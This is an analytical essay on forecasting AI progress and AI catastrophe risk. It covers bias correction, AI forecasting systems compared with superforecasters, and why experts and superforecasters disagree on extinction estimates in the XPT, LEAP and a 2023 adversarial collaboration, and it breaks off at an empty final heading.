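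Pushing forecasts away from 50% suited the Good Judgment Project's questions, on which change happened only about a fifth of the time. On the AI milestones that superforecasters underestimated, it would have increased the error. For example, multiplying a forecast's probit by 1.5 turns 20% into about 10%. If AI then reaches the milestone, the squared error rises from 0.64 to 0.80. An analyst who adopts this method because it performed best on geopolitical questions could therefore increase the bias that needs correcting.

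For superforecasters, plain averaging did about as well as more elaborate methods, except very close to the outcome. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the disagreement among superforecasters was noise and that they had little private information to combine. These findings cover only forecasts made at most 60 days ahead. For longer horizons, they suggest first giving everyone a relevant base rate to reduce bias, then averaging to reduce noise. That is sensible for wars and elections, but AI questions often lack an agreed base rate, which may be what causes the bias.

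### Correcting for a past lean

If a group's past forecasts were too low, raising its next ones by the same amount reduces the average error only if more than half of that bias would have recurred. Suppose last year's forecasts of test scores were 20 points too low on average, and an analyst adds 20 points to this year's. If the original forecasts would have been 12 points too low, the adjusted ones are 8 points too high, which is a smaller error. If the original forecasts would have been only 5 points too low, the adjusted ones are 15 points too high, which is a larger error.

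The dispute about luck and fault is therefore also a dispute about how much to correct. If last year's lean was all fault, the forecasts need the full shift, and if it was all luck, they need none. When the lean is a mixture, the best shift is a fraction of it:

variance of lasting lean / (variance of lasting lean + variance of luck)

If the lasting lean and the yearly luck have equal variance around zero, the best correction after one year is half of the observed lean. Averaging over four separate years cuts the variance of the luck to a quarter, so the best correction rises to 80% of the average lean. Four more benchmarks in the same year would not have this effect, because they would share the same luck.

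Adding the same correction to all the forecasts for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed could have reduced or increased their error, depending on its size. The median forecasts were 20 points too low for Cybench, the cybersecurity test, 12.6 too low for computer use and 0.7 too low for FrontierMath, but 7.1 too high for SWE-bench Verified. The mean squared error across these four was 152. Adding 10 points to every forecast would have reduced it to 121. Adding 20, enough to correct Cybench exactly, would have raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast to an impossible 108%. Even with that forecast capped at 100%, the mean squared error would have risen to 198.

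The impossible score also shows why test points are a poor unit for this correction. A growth rate, a number of months or a shift in probits is usually better. Satopää and colleagues tested a correction of this last kind, called recalibration:

new forecast = Φ(a + b × average probit)

Here a moves every forecast up or down, and b stretches or shrinks them. The analyst chooses both from past questions with known outcomes. If forecasters lean towards slow AI progress, a should be positive. A value of 0.5 would turn 20% into about 37%. When Satopää and colleagues recalibrated forecasts and also gave extra weight to recent forecasts and accurate people, recalibration produced nearly all the reduction in bias. But at the longer horizons it sometimes added noise, probably because it was fitted to chance patterns in the past data. They had far more resolved questions than anyone has about AI, so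 the risk of adding noise would be greater for AI forecasts.

Correcting the same bias twice also overshoots. Todd reports fixing the two mistakes behind the slow forecasts by the end of 2025, so adjusting later forecasts for the old bias would correct those mistakes again. In the AI Futures Project's case, an error in a graph that accompanied *AI 2027* made the group look strongly biased towards fast progress. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the group's actual model at the scenario's speed, which is almost exactly right. Slowing the group's later forecasts by a third would therefore correct for a bias that came from the graph.

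An analyst can also infer little about a forecaster's bias on one subject from their bias on another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and concludes that its technical predictions held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on to how AI turns out. If so, a correction estimated from forecasts of benchmark scores will apply to a shrinking share of the questions people care about, and a good record on those forecasts will be a weaker reason to trust a forecaster.

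### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems could in principle escape some of this. They do not tire, they can answer thousands of questions, and developers can measure and correct their errors on a large scale. They have become very good at ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to score above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

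"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because too few resolved questions can hide a real difference. The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

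Live contests don't have this weakness. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. A year earlier de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Superforecasters may also have been slow to see this coming. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in early 2026 expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. Probable parity in July makes 2028 look late, though it does not prove the forecast wrong.

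Yet according to Alexander, these systems were among the forecasters who gave 5% to a prize problem in 2026. Success on ordinary questions evidently does not remove directional bias about AI, and there are signs that it doesn't automatically carry over to other unusual questions either. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if some other event occurred.

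A likely reason for the shared lean is that AI systems learn from people. They read the same news and commentary, and on ForecastBench's market questions they receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared forecasters' scores with the scores they would have earned by repeating that price. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price. Because a few of 527 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck alone, Dominus corrected for the number of tests, after which none did better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that stays near the market price will share the market's accuracy but also its errors, including any underestimate of AI progress.

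Training may add to the problem. Turtel and colleagues trained language models on news questions, only 27% of which resolved "yes". A system that learns to expect that rate will do well on most news but badly in a field where unlikely-looking things keep happening. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, recommends combining an AI system's forecasts, recalibrating them afterwards and capping the extreme ones. Those adjustments also depend on past questions, so they will help with AI progress only if the past questions include enough about AI.

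Adding AI systems to a panel of people may therefore improve its accuracy less than their individual records suggest. If ten systems have errors with a correlation of 0.9, because they use similar models and read the same sources, they count as 1.1 independent forecasters. If they also shared the human panel's directional bias, their agreement with it would make the forecast look more reliable without making it more accurate.

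## The gap between groups on catastrophic risk

Because nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction by 2100, evidence of bias in them has to come from comparing people and examining their reasons. The XPT is still the most detailed source for this. Hadshar gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, where a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of odds | Gap in log-odds |
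|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 1.8 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 5.3 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 3.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.1 |

The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A probability of 3% means odds of 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.031 and log-odds of −3.5. A probability of 0.38% means odds of 0.0038 and log-odds of −5.6. The log-odds differ by 2.1, which means the first odds are roughly eight times the second.

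The gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction risk grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but in log-odds it shrinks from 5.3 to 2.1. The log-odds gap is larger for 2030 because superforecasters considered extinction by then practically impossible, while the experts considered it merely very unlikely.

Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about extinction comes from their forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. They differ much less about whether such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that, if AI causes a catastrophe, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 18% and experts put it at 25%. These figures are rough, because a ratio of medians is not the median of individual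 forecasters' ratios.

Specialists and superforecasters may differ more on pathogens than on AI when the gap is measured in log-odds. The Forecasting Research Institute, comparing percentage points, found them furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction by nuclear war, a reader's comment on the institute's announcement gives medians of 0.55% for specialists in nuclear risk and 0.074% for superforecasters, a gap of 2.0 in log-odds, which is almost the same as for AI. For extinction by pathogens, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report medians of 1.01% and 0.012%, a gap of 4.4, though only seven specialists answered. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. An explanation that applies only to AI is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

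### Why noise is not enough

Individual estimates differ far more than the group medians, which differ by a factor of eight. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and a few people answered exactly zero. Two of the AI experts gave very low answers, and the rest gave answers ranging from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

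A few extreme answers can stretch a range, so it helps to assume a more typical spread. Suppose the log-odds in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3, which means that people's odds commonly differ from the median by a factor of ten. With medians 2.1 apart, a randomly chosen superforecaster would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen expert about one time in four, so group membership would be a poor guide to a person's opinion.

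But the medians could still differ reliably. Suppose the two groups really have the same opinion and all the variation is independent noise. The random error of a median is roughly

1.25 × standard deviation / √(number of people)

The random error of the median is 0.53 for 29 experts and 0.31 for 88 superforecasters, so the difference between the medians would have a random error of √(0.53² + 0.31²) = 0.62. A gap of 2.1 is 3.4 times that, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

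Noise would need a standard deviation of about 3.9, or a factor of 50 in each direction, to produce such a gap even one time in twenty. Someone who really believed in a 1% chance of extinction would then answer above 33% or below 0.02% about a third of the time. Some superforecasters' answers do differ by that much, but these differences have a limited effect on the median. Its random error depends on how closely answers bunch near the middle, and people who round to 1% or 5% bunch a good deal. According to another comment on the institute's announcement, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for extinction from all causes was only twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for experts.

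This calculation covers only independent noise, so either group, or both, could still have a directional bias. If the right estimate given the evidence available in 2022 was 1.1%, the experts were too high by about 1.05 in log-odds and the superforecasters were too low by the same amount. If it was 10%, both were too low, the experts by 1.3 and the superforecasters by 3.4. The two errors differ by 2.1 whatever the right estimate was, so the medians alone can't show which group was biased or whether both were.

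### Information and starting assumptions

Specialists could give higher estimates because they know more about AI. If the relevant knowledge consisted of facts, they could have shared it, yet months of discussion moved neither side much. The teams' written reasons also don't suggest that one side had facts the other lacked. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that an AI system might have many possible methods and need to succeed only once. Anyone can follow these arguments without technical training. Specialists may still have a feel for the technology that is hard to put into words, and the AI benchmark results somewhat support this.

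People can also disagree because they start from different base rates. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, mostly superforecasters. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans came. The historical record doesn't settle which base rate applies to AI.

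Evidence doesn't necessarily remove a difference of this kind. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability, is simple in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose both groups see a worrying incident and agree that it is five times more likely in a world headed for extinction than in one that isn't. The experts' estimate of extinction risk rises from 3% to 13%, and the superforecasters' rises from 0.38% to 1.9%. Because both groups used the same likelihood ratio, the gap in log-odds is still 2.1, but the gap in percentage points has grown from 2.6 to 11.5.

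Past errors in forecasting AI benchmark results are evidence against the skeptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI's abilities. They provide little evidence about whether a very capable AI system could or would kill everyone, which is the skeptics' other main doubt.

### Selection into the groups

People who worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and the XPT's recruiting probably added to this selection effect. The organisers approached groups that work on existential risk and advertised on a forum for effective altruists. In reply to a reader, Williams and the institute wrote that they would expect the tournament's biological specialists to be more concerned about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health-security conference. The same is presumably true of the AI specialists.

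Even mild selection could create the whole gap without anyone changing their mind or learning anything. Suppose people who know about AI have the same median as superforecasters, 0.38%, and the typical tenfold spread assumed above. If every tenfold increase in the odds a person gives to extinction makes them 2.5 times as likely to join the field or the tournament, the median among those who join will be 3%.

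Selection doesn't show that the experts' estimate is too high. Some of them may have gone into AI safety because they examined the arguments and found them sound, in which case selection would bring in information along with any bias. There is also some evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole gap. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers with an invitation that did not mention risk, and they gave a median of 5%, though for a broader question that included a permanent loss of human power. The XPT's organisers surveyed members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI. Neither group consists of people who went into AI safety, yet both medians are closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters'.

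Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title on questions where the status quo held about four times out of five, so a habit of expecting little change would have helped them qualify. The scoring also hardly tested how they handle very small probabilities. If many events each have a true probability of 3%, a forecaster who always says 0.38% has an expected Brier score only (0.03 − 0.0038)² = 0.0007 worse than one who says 3%. Superforecasters beat untrained individuals by 0.11, about 160 times as much. Their record shows skill, but it would be almost the same if they all underestimated the probability of rare disasters eightfold.

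### Readings of the question and very small numbers

The groups may have had different events in mind. If experts thought that even a few thousand survivors were unlikely, while superforecasters pictured people surviving on remote islands, that alone would make them disagree about extinction. But this difference should not affect their forecasts of whether a tenth of humanity would die, where the gap is 1.8, so it can explain only a small part of the 2.1 gap on extinction.

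It is less clear what counts as "caused by AI." In a parallel case, the biological questions, experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for particular events, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons, but very different ones for the total risk. Williams and the institute suggest that the experts may have been thinking of routes the specific questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates of the parts. In the latter case, the overall estimate might reflect a general attitude more than a calculation.

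People also have difficulty using tiny numbers, as the "1 in X" experiment with members of the public showed. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since most experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader rightly answered that "smaller" could still be very large. The wording would produce the entire gap if it raised the experts' answers by only eight times as much as the superforecasters'. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on either group.

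The XPT medians partly fit this explanation. The two groups' odds differ most for 2030, where the estimates are smallest, as expected if experts were reluctant to write several zeros after the decimal point. But a real disagreement about how soon AI could become dangerous would produce the same pattern. The background material doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%, but both groups saw the list, so it could have caused a gap only if one group relied on it more.

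Participants' spending choices suggest that the groups' attitudes differ less than their probability estimates do. When Hadshar and the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. Some skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues called a 1% risk high, so a superforecaster who estimates 0.38% may be quite worried.

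### Substitutes for outcomes

Researchers have also looked for something measurable today that might correlate with the accuracy of long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on already resolved questions, the obvious candidate, was almost unrelated to XPT participants' beliefs about long-term risk.

This finding rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. With at most 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 could go undetected by chance. The scores also reflect a lot of luck, because little changed on many of the questions. If luck made up three quarters of the variation in scores, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.3. More questions resolve in 2030, and the groups' forecasts differ widely on some of them. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial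 general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. An early arrival of such AI would show who was right about how soon it would arrive, but it wouldn't settle how dangerous it is.

Another candidate is skill at predicting other participants' answers, which the tournament rewarded on its long-run questions. Participants who were better at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people) and 0.24% among the best fifth of experts (five people). Both figures are well below the medians for their full groups, and the gap between them is only 1.0 in log-odds.

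Superforecasters did better at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar and the institute note that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Familiarity could therefore explain their advantage, so the result is not good evidence that better judges see less danger.

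People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other people's long-range estimates. Suppose everyone guesses the superforecasters' median by going halfway, in log-odds, from the true figure of 0.38% to their own opinion. A person who believes 10% will guess 2%, and a person who believes 0.2% will guess 0.28%. The second guess is far better, and would be just as much better if the real danger were 10%. The reward goes to people whose opinions are ordinary for the group. (This doesn't explain why the best predictors were *below* the median, but there were only 21 of them.)

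There is evidence that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. In the XPT, though, that accuracy had almost no relation to beliefs about risk, so this evidence is a weak basis for judging forecasts about 2100.

Karger and colleagues also noticed that the most worried participants gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They take this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when embarrassing feedback is far off. That may be so, but a person who thinks AI will be harmless until it greatly surpasses humans, and then very dangerous, would give the same forecasts. The skeptics' low long-run estimates are also just as far from getting any feedback.

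### The 2026 forecasts

LEAP asked its panel new questions about AI risk between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause a major harm event, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035.

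On this question superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts, but the old disagreement could remain, because forecasters can agree on the chance of an event that kills at least 50 people and disagree on the chance of one that kills 800 million. Suppose two forecasters both give the smaller event a 66% chance. One thinks that every tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event 21% less likely, and the other thinks 37%. There are about seven tenfold increases between 50 and 800 million, so the first forecaster gives a catastrophe roughly a 12.5% chance and the second gives it 2.4%. These are close to the XPT medians for experts and superforecasters respectively.

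LEAP also asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, supposing either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
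| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Changing the scenario moves the median expert forecast for 2100 by 1.7 in log-odds, which is almost as large as the gap between the XPT's experts and its superforecasters. Experts attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. The institute's article doesn't give superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed on this question.

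Experts gave 12% in the XPT in 2022 and 2% or 10% in LEAP, depending on the scenario, but the two projects asked different questions, so the lower figures aren't evidence that experts have become less worried. The XPT asked for one estimate across all possible futures, while LEAP asked for estimates within particular scenarios. Someone who gives 10% under rapid progress and 2% in the other scenario, and treats these as the only possibilities, has an overall estimate of 3.6% if rapid progress has a 20% chance and 6% if it has a 50% chance. The projects also recruited different kinds of experts. Measuring a change would require putting the XPT's exact question to a comparable sample or, better, to the same participants.

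Another survey, from June 2026, shows that estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts were counting anything with over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a single very costly cyberattack would qualify.

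### Capabilities or consequences

Experts may expect more harm because they expect more capable AI, or because they think a given level of capability is more dangerous. The final XPT survey separated these to some extent by asking participants to suppose that advanced AI arrives by 2070. Hadshar gives the answers of the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts who responded:

| Suppose that by 2070 | AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in log-odds |
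|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 2.2 |
| Artificial general intelligence exists | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 1.8 |
| World GDP grows over 15% in a year | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 1.1 |
| Artificial general intelligence exists | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 0.9 |
| World GDP grows over 15% in a year | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 0.5 |

If both groups assume that artificial general intelligence exists, the gap shrinks by only about a sixth, so most of the disagreement is about what such AI would do. If they assume explosive economic growth, the gap shrinks by half, perhaps because that assumption also settles part of the argument about AI's effects. Extending the forecasts by another century brings the groups closer still, which suggests that they partly disagree about *when* AI would cause extinction. There are so few experts, though, that one person's choice between 3% and 5% can move a median.

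Rosenberg and colleagues found a sharper version of the same disagreement. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI will exceed human mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Yet at the end of the study, the skeptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 0.12%, and the worried group's was still 20%. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of this gap isn't typical. The medians were closer, at 30% and 40%, for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450, so passing the 95% mark evidently means something different to each group.

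A larger study of economic forecasts also points to differing views of AI's consequences as a source of disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, analyzes answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy both overall and in each scenario. Their answers help show whether differences in the overall forecasts come from views about AI's capabilities or its economic effects. If two people both expect 4% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, but give rapid progress chances of 10% and 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6% because they disagree about capabilities. If they instead both give rapid progress a 20% chance and still expect 2% growth without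 it, but expect 3% and 8% growth with it, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2% because they disagree about effects.

The experts' long-run growth forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of rapid AI progress, rather than its likelihood. Superforecasters and economists gave rapid progress similar chances on average, 12.6% and 14.0%. In that scenario, the median economist expected economic growth of 3.5% a year around 2050, the median superforecaster 4.0%, and the median AI expert 5.3%. As with forecasts of extinction, the differences between groups were small compared with those within each group. However, these forecasts concern growth rather than catastrophe, and people with unusual views of AI may be overrepresented because only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey.

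A pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute addressed danger more directly, but it had only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress will at least triple in speed before 2029, so that two years bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When participants were asked to assume that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

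The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the consequences of AI progress. The pilot covered four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, a gap of at least 3.8 in log-odds. When asked to suppose that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern for people who agree about the evidence but have different starting assumptions.

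METR calls these results only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Participants' written reasons also show that they did not all imagine the same future. Experts generally took a tripling of speed to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this. Some of the apparent disagreement about consequences may therefore still be disagreement about capabilities.

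## What persuasion experiments show about the disagreement

In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the danger even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress. They may start from different assumptions, or they may never have properly heard each other's reasons. Researchers have tested the second explanation by having the two sides debate and recording whether their estimates change.

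### What each explanation predicts

If the gap were noise, everyone would have roughly the same vague opinion, and one group's median would be higher only because more of its members happened to write a large number. If researchers asked them again, they would write different numbers, and most of the gap should disappear. If luck had produced only a third of the gap, about a third should disappear. Showing people one another's estimates should also shrink the gap, because people who know their own number is largely arbitrary have good reason to move towards the average. Noise from a lasting personal habit, such as rounding every small probability up to 1%, would persist when researchers asked the same people again, but the gap it produced should not reappear in the same direction among new participants.

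If one group had information that the other lacked, asking again would change nothing, but exchanging reasons should narrow the gap. A superforecaster who hears about a worrying experiment can take it into account, as the specialist who ran it can.

If the groups start from different assumptions, each side could learn to restate the other's case accurately and still barely change its own estimate. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. Few arguments are that strong, and an argument the skeptic already knows provides no new evidence.

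A stubborn bias would produce much the same results as honest differences in starting assumptions. Someone who wants AI to be harmless, or wants their own work on its dangers to matter, can also recite an opposing argument and ignore it. Persuasion experiments can therefore provide evidence against noise or unshared information as explanations for the disagreement, but they can hardly distinguish bias from honest differences in starting assumptions.

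### Aumann's agreement theorem

Lasting disagreement looks suspicious partly because of a theorem by Robert Aumann, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises. The theorem applies to two people who reason by Bayes' rule and would assign the same probabilities if they had seen no evidence. If their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge (each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

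The coin game, in which forecasters give the probability of two heads, shows that rational people can agree without meeting in the middle. Suppose one person sees the first toss land heads and says 0.5, while another sees the second toss land tails and says 0. The first person can infer from the 0 that the other saw a tail, and so moves to 0 as well. If both had seen heads, both would say 0.5, and each would then realise that the other had also seen heads and move to 1.

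Debates about AI don't meet these conditions. Nothing like a fair coin gives everyone the same starting probability of extinction, and critics of the theorem's practical relevance doubt the assumption of identical starting points most. It is also hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge, especially when people speak in front of their own side.

Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose the first person in the coin game thinks there is an even chance that the second never saw the toss and is saying 0 or 0.5 at random. After hearing 0, the first person should move from 0.5 only to 0.25, so the two still disagree. Lasting disagreement shows that at least one of Aumann's conditions fails, but not which one, and having different starting assumptions is not in itself irrational.

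### Four months of argument in the XPT

XPT participants went through four stages of deliberation, according to Hadshar. Karger explains in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) that the organisers wanted to reward good explanations, persuasion and changes of mind as well as thoughtful forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried out bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

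Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In the tournament's final survey, which fewer people answered, the gap between the two groups' medians for extinction by AI was practically the same in log-odds as in the main forecasts. We would not expect this if the disagreement were pure noise, although people may have remembered their earlier answers.

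Karger and colleagues write that participants' lack of movement would be puzzling if they were Bayesians working methodically through the evidence. It would be less puzzling if those Bayesians had started from different assumptions and had little new evidence to share. Participants may also have shared very little of the evidence they had.

Some participants' comments on the institute's announcement support this last possibility. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning. The notes from this person's dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, seemed hastily written. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not recall ever doing so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter thought the dropout of about half the experts had contributed,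 but gave more weight to bias on both sides and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The worried side may also have argued its case badly. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who admitted to having mostly forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI advances were hype, and to being unprepared to argue with them. The people who left comments may not be typical, but if their experience was common, the XPT was a weak test of whether exchanging reasons can close the gap.

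### Eight weeks with 22 people

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a more intensive test in April and May 2023, which they called an adversarial collaboration because opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their views well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this second group.

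The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants debated in an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. The organisers asked each pair to summarise each other's views on these calls, then look for questions that might settle the dispute. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned specialists in AI risk, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, so the project tested the skeptics' resistance to argument more thoroughly than the worried group's.

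At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side. For the skeptics, both groups listed the arguments that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the worried group, both listed the arguments that progress has been fast and that nobody knows how to make powerful AI systems share human goals. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the skeptics left out the worried group's first argument, that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. That argument is about who has the burden of proof, which may be the hardest point for either side to take in. Still, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of so large a gap.

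### Who moved, and why

| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Worried group, start | Worried group, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The two groups' answers never overlapped. If all the answers had been random, the chance that every worried participant would start above every skeptic would be less than one in 700,000. The organisers had chosen the groups for their opinions, so a gap was expected. But they chose the skeptics partly for their forecasts in the XPT, which had ended about five months earlier, and nine of the 11 still started below 1%, so these opinions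 had lasted too long to be arbitrary numbers.

Six members of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each change had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have gone down only one time in 64. But most of the movement may have had little to do with the skeptics. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they had changed their estimates because of this attention or the prospect of regulation. A fourth had learned that early humans drove fewer related species to extinction than the participant had thought. A fifth gave more weight to futures in which AI takes control but people survive, partly because of discussions in the forum. The sixth gave no reason. The project had no comparison group that followed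 the same news without the debates, so nobody can tell how much the debates contributed.

The skeptics' changes had no clear direction. Five raised their estimates for substantive reasons, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic thought there was an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They noticed that this was inconsistent with their current estimate and multiplied it by ten, but later changed it again with "very little in the way of logic". Another doubled an estimate only because most other people's were higher. These tiny probabilities contain some noise, but it is small compared with the distance between the groups.

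### Measuring what an answer is worth

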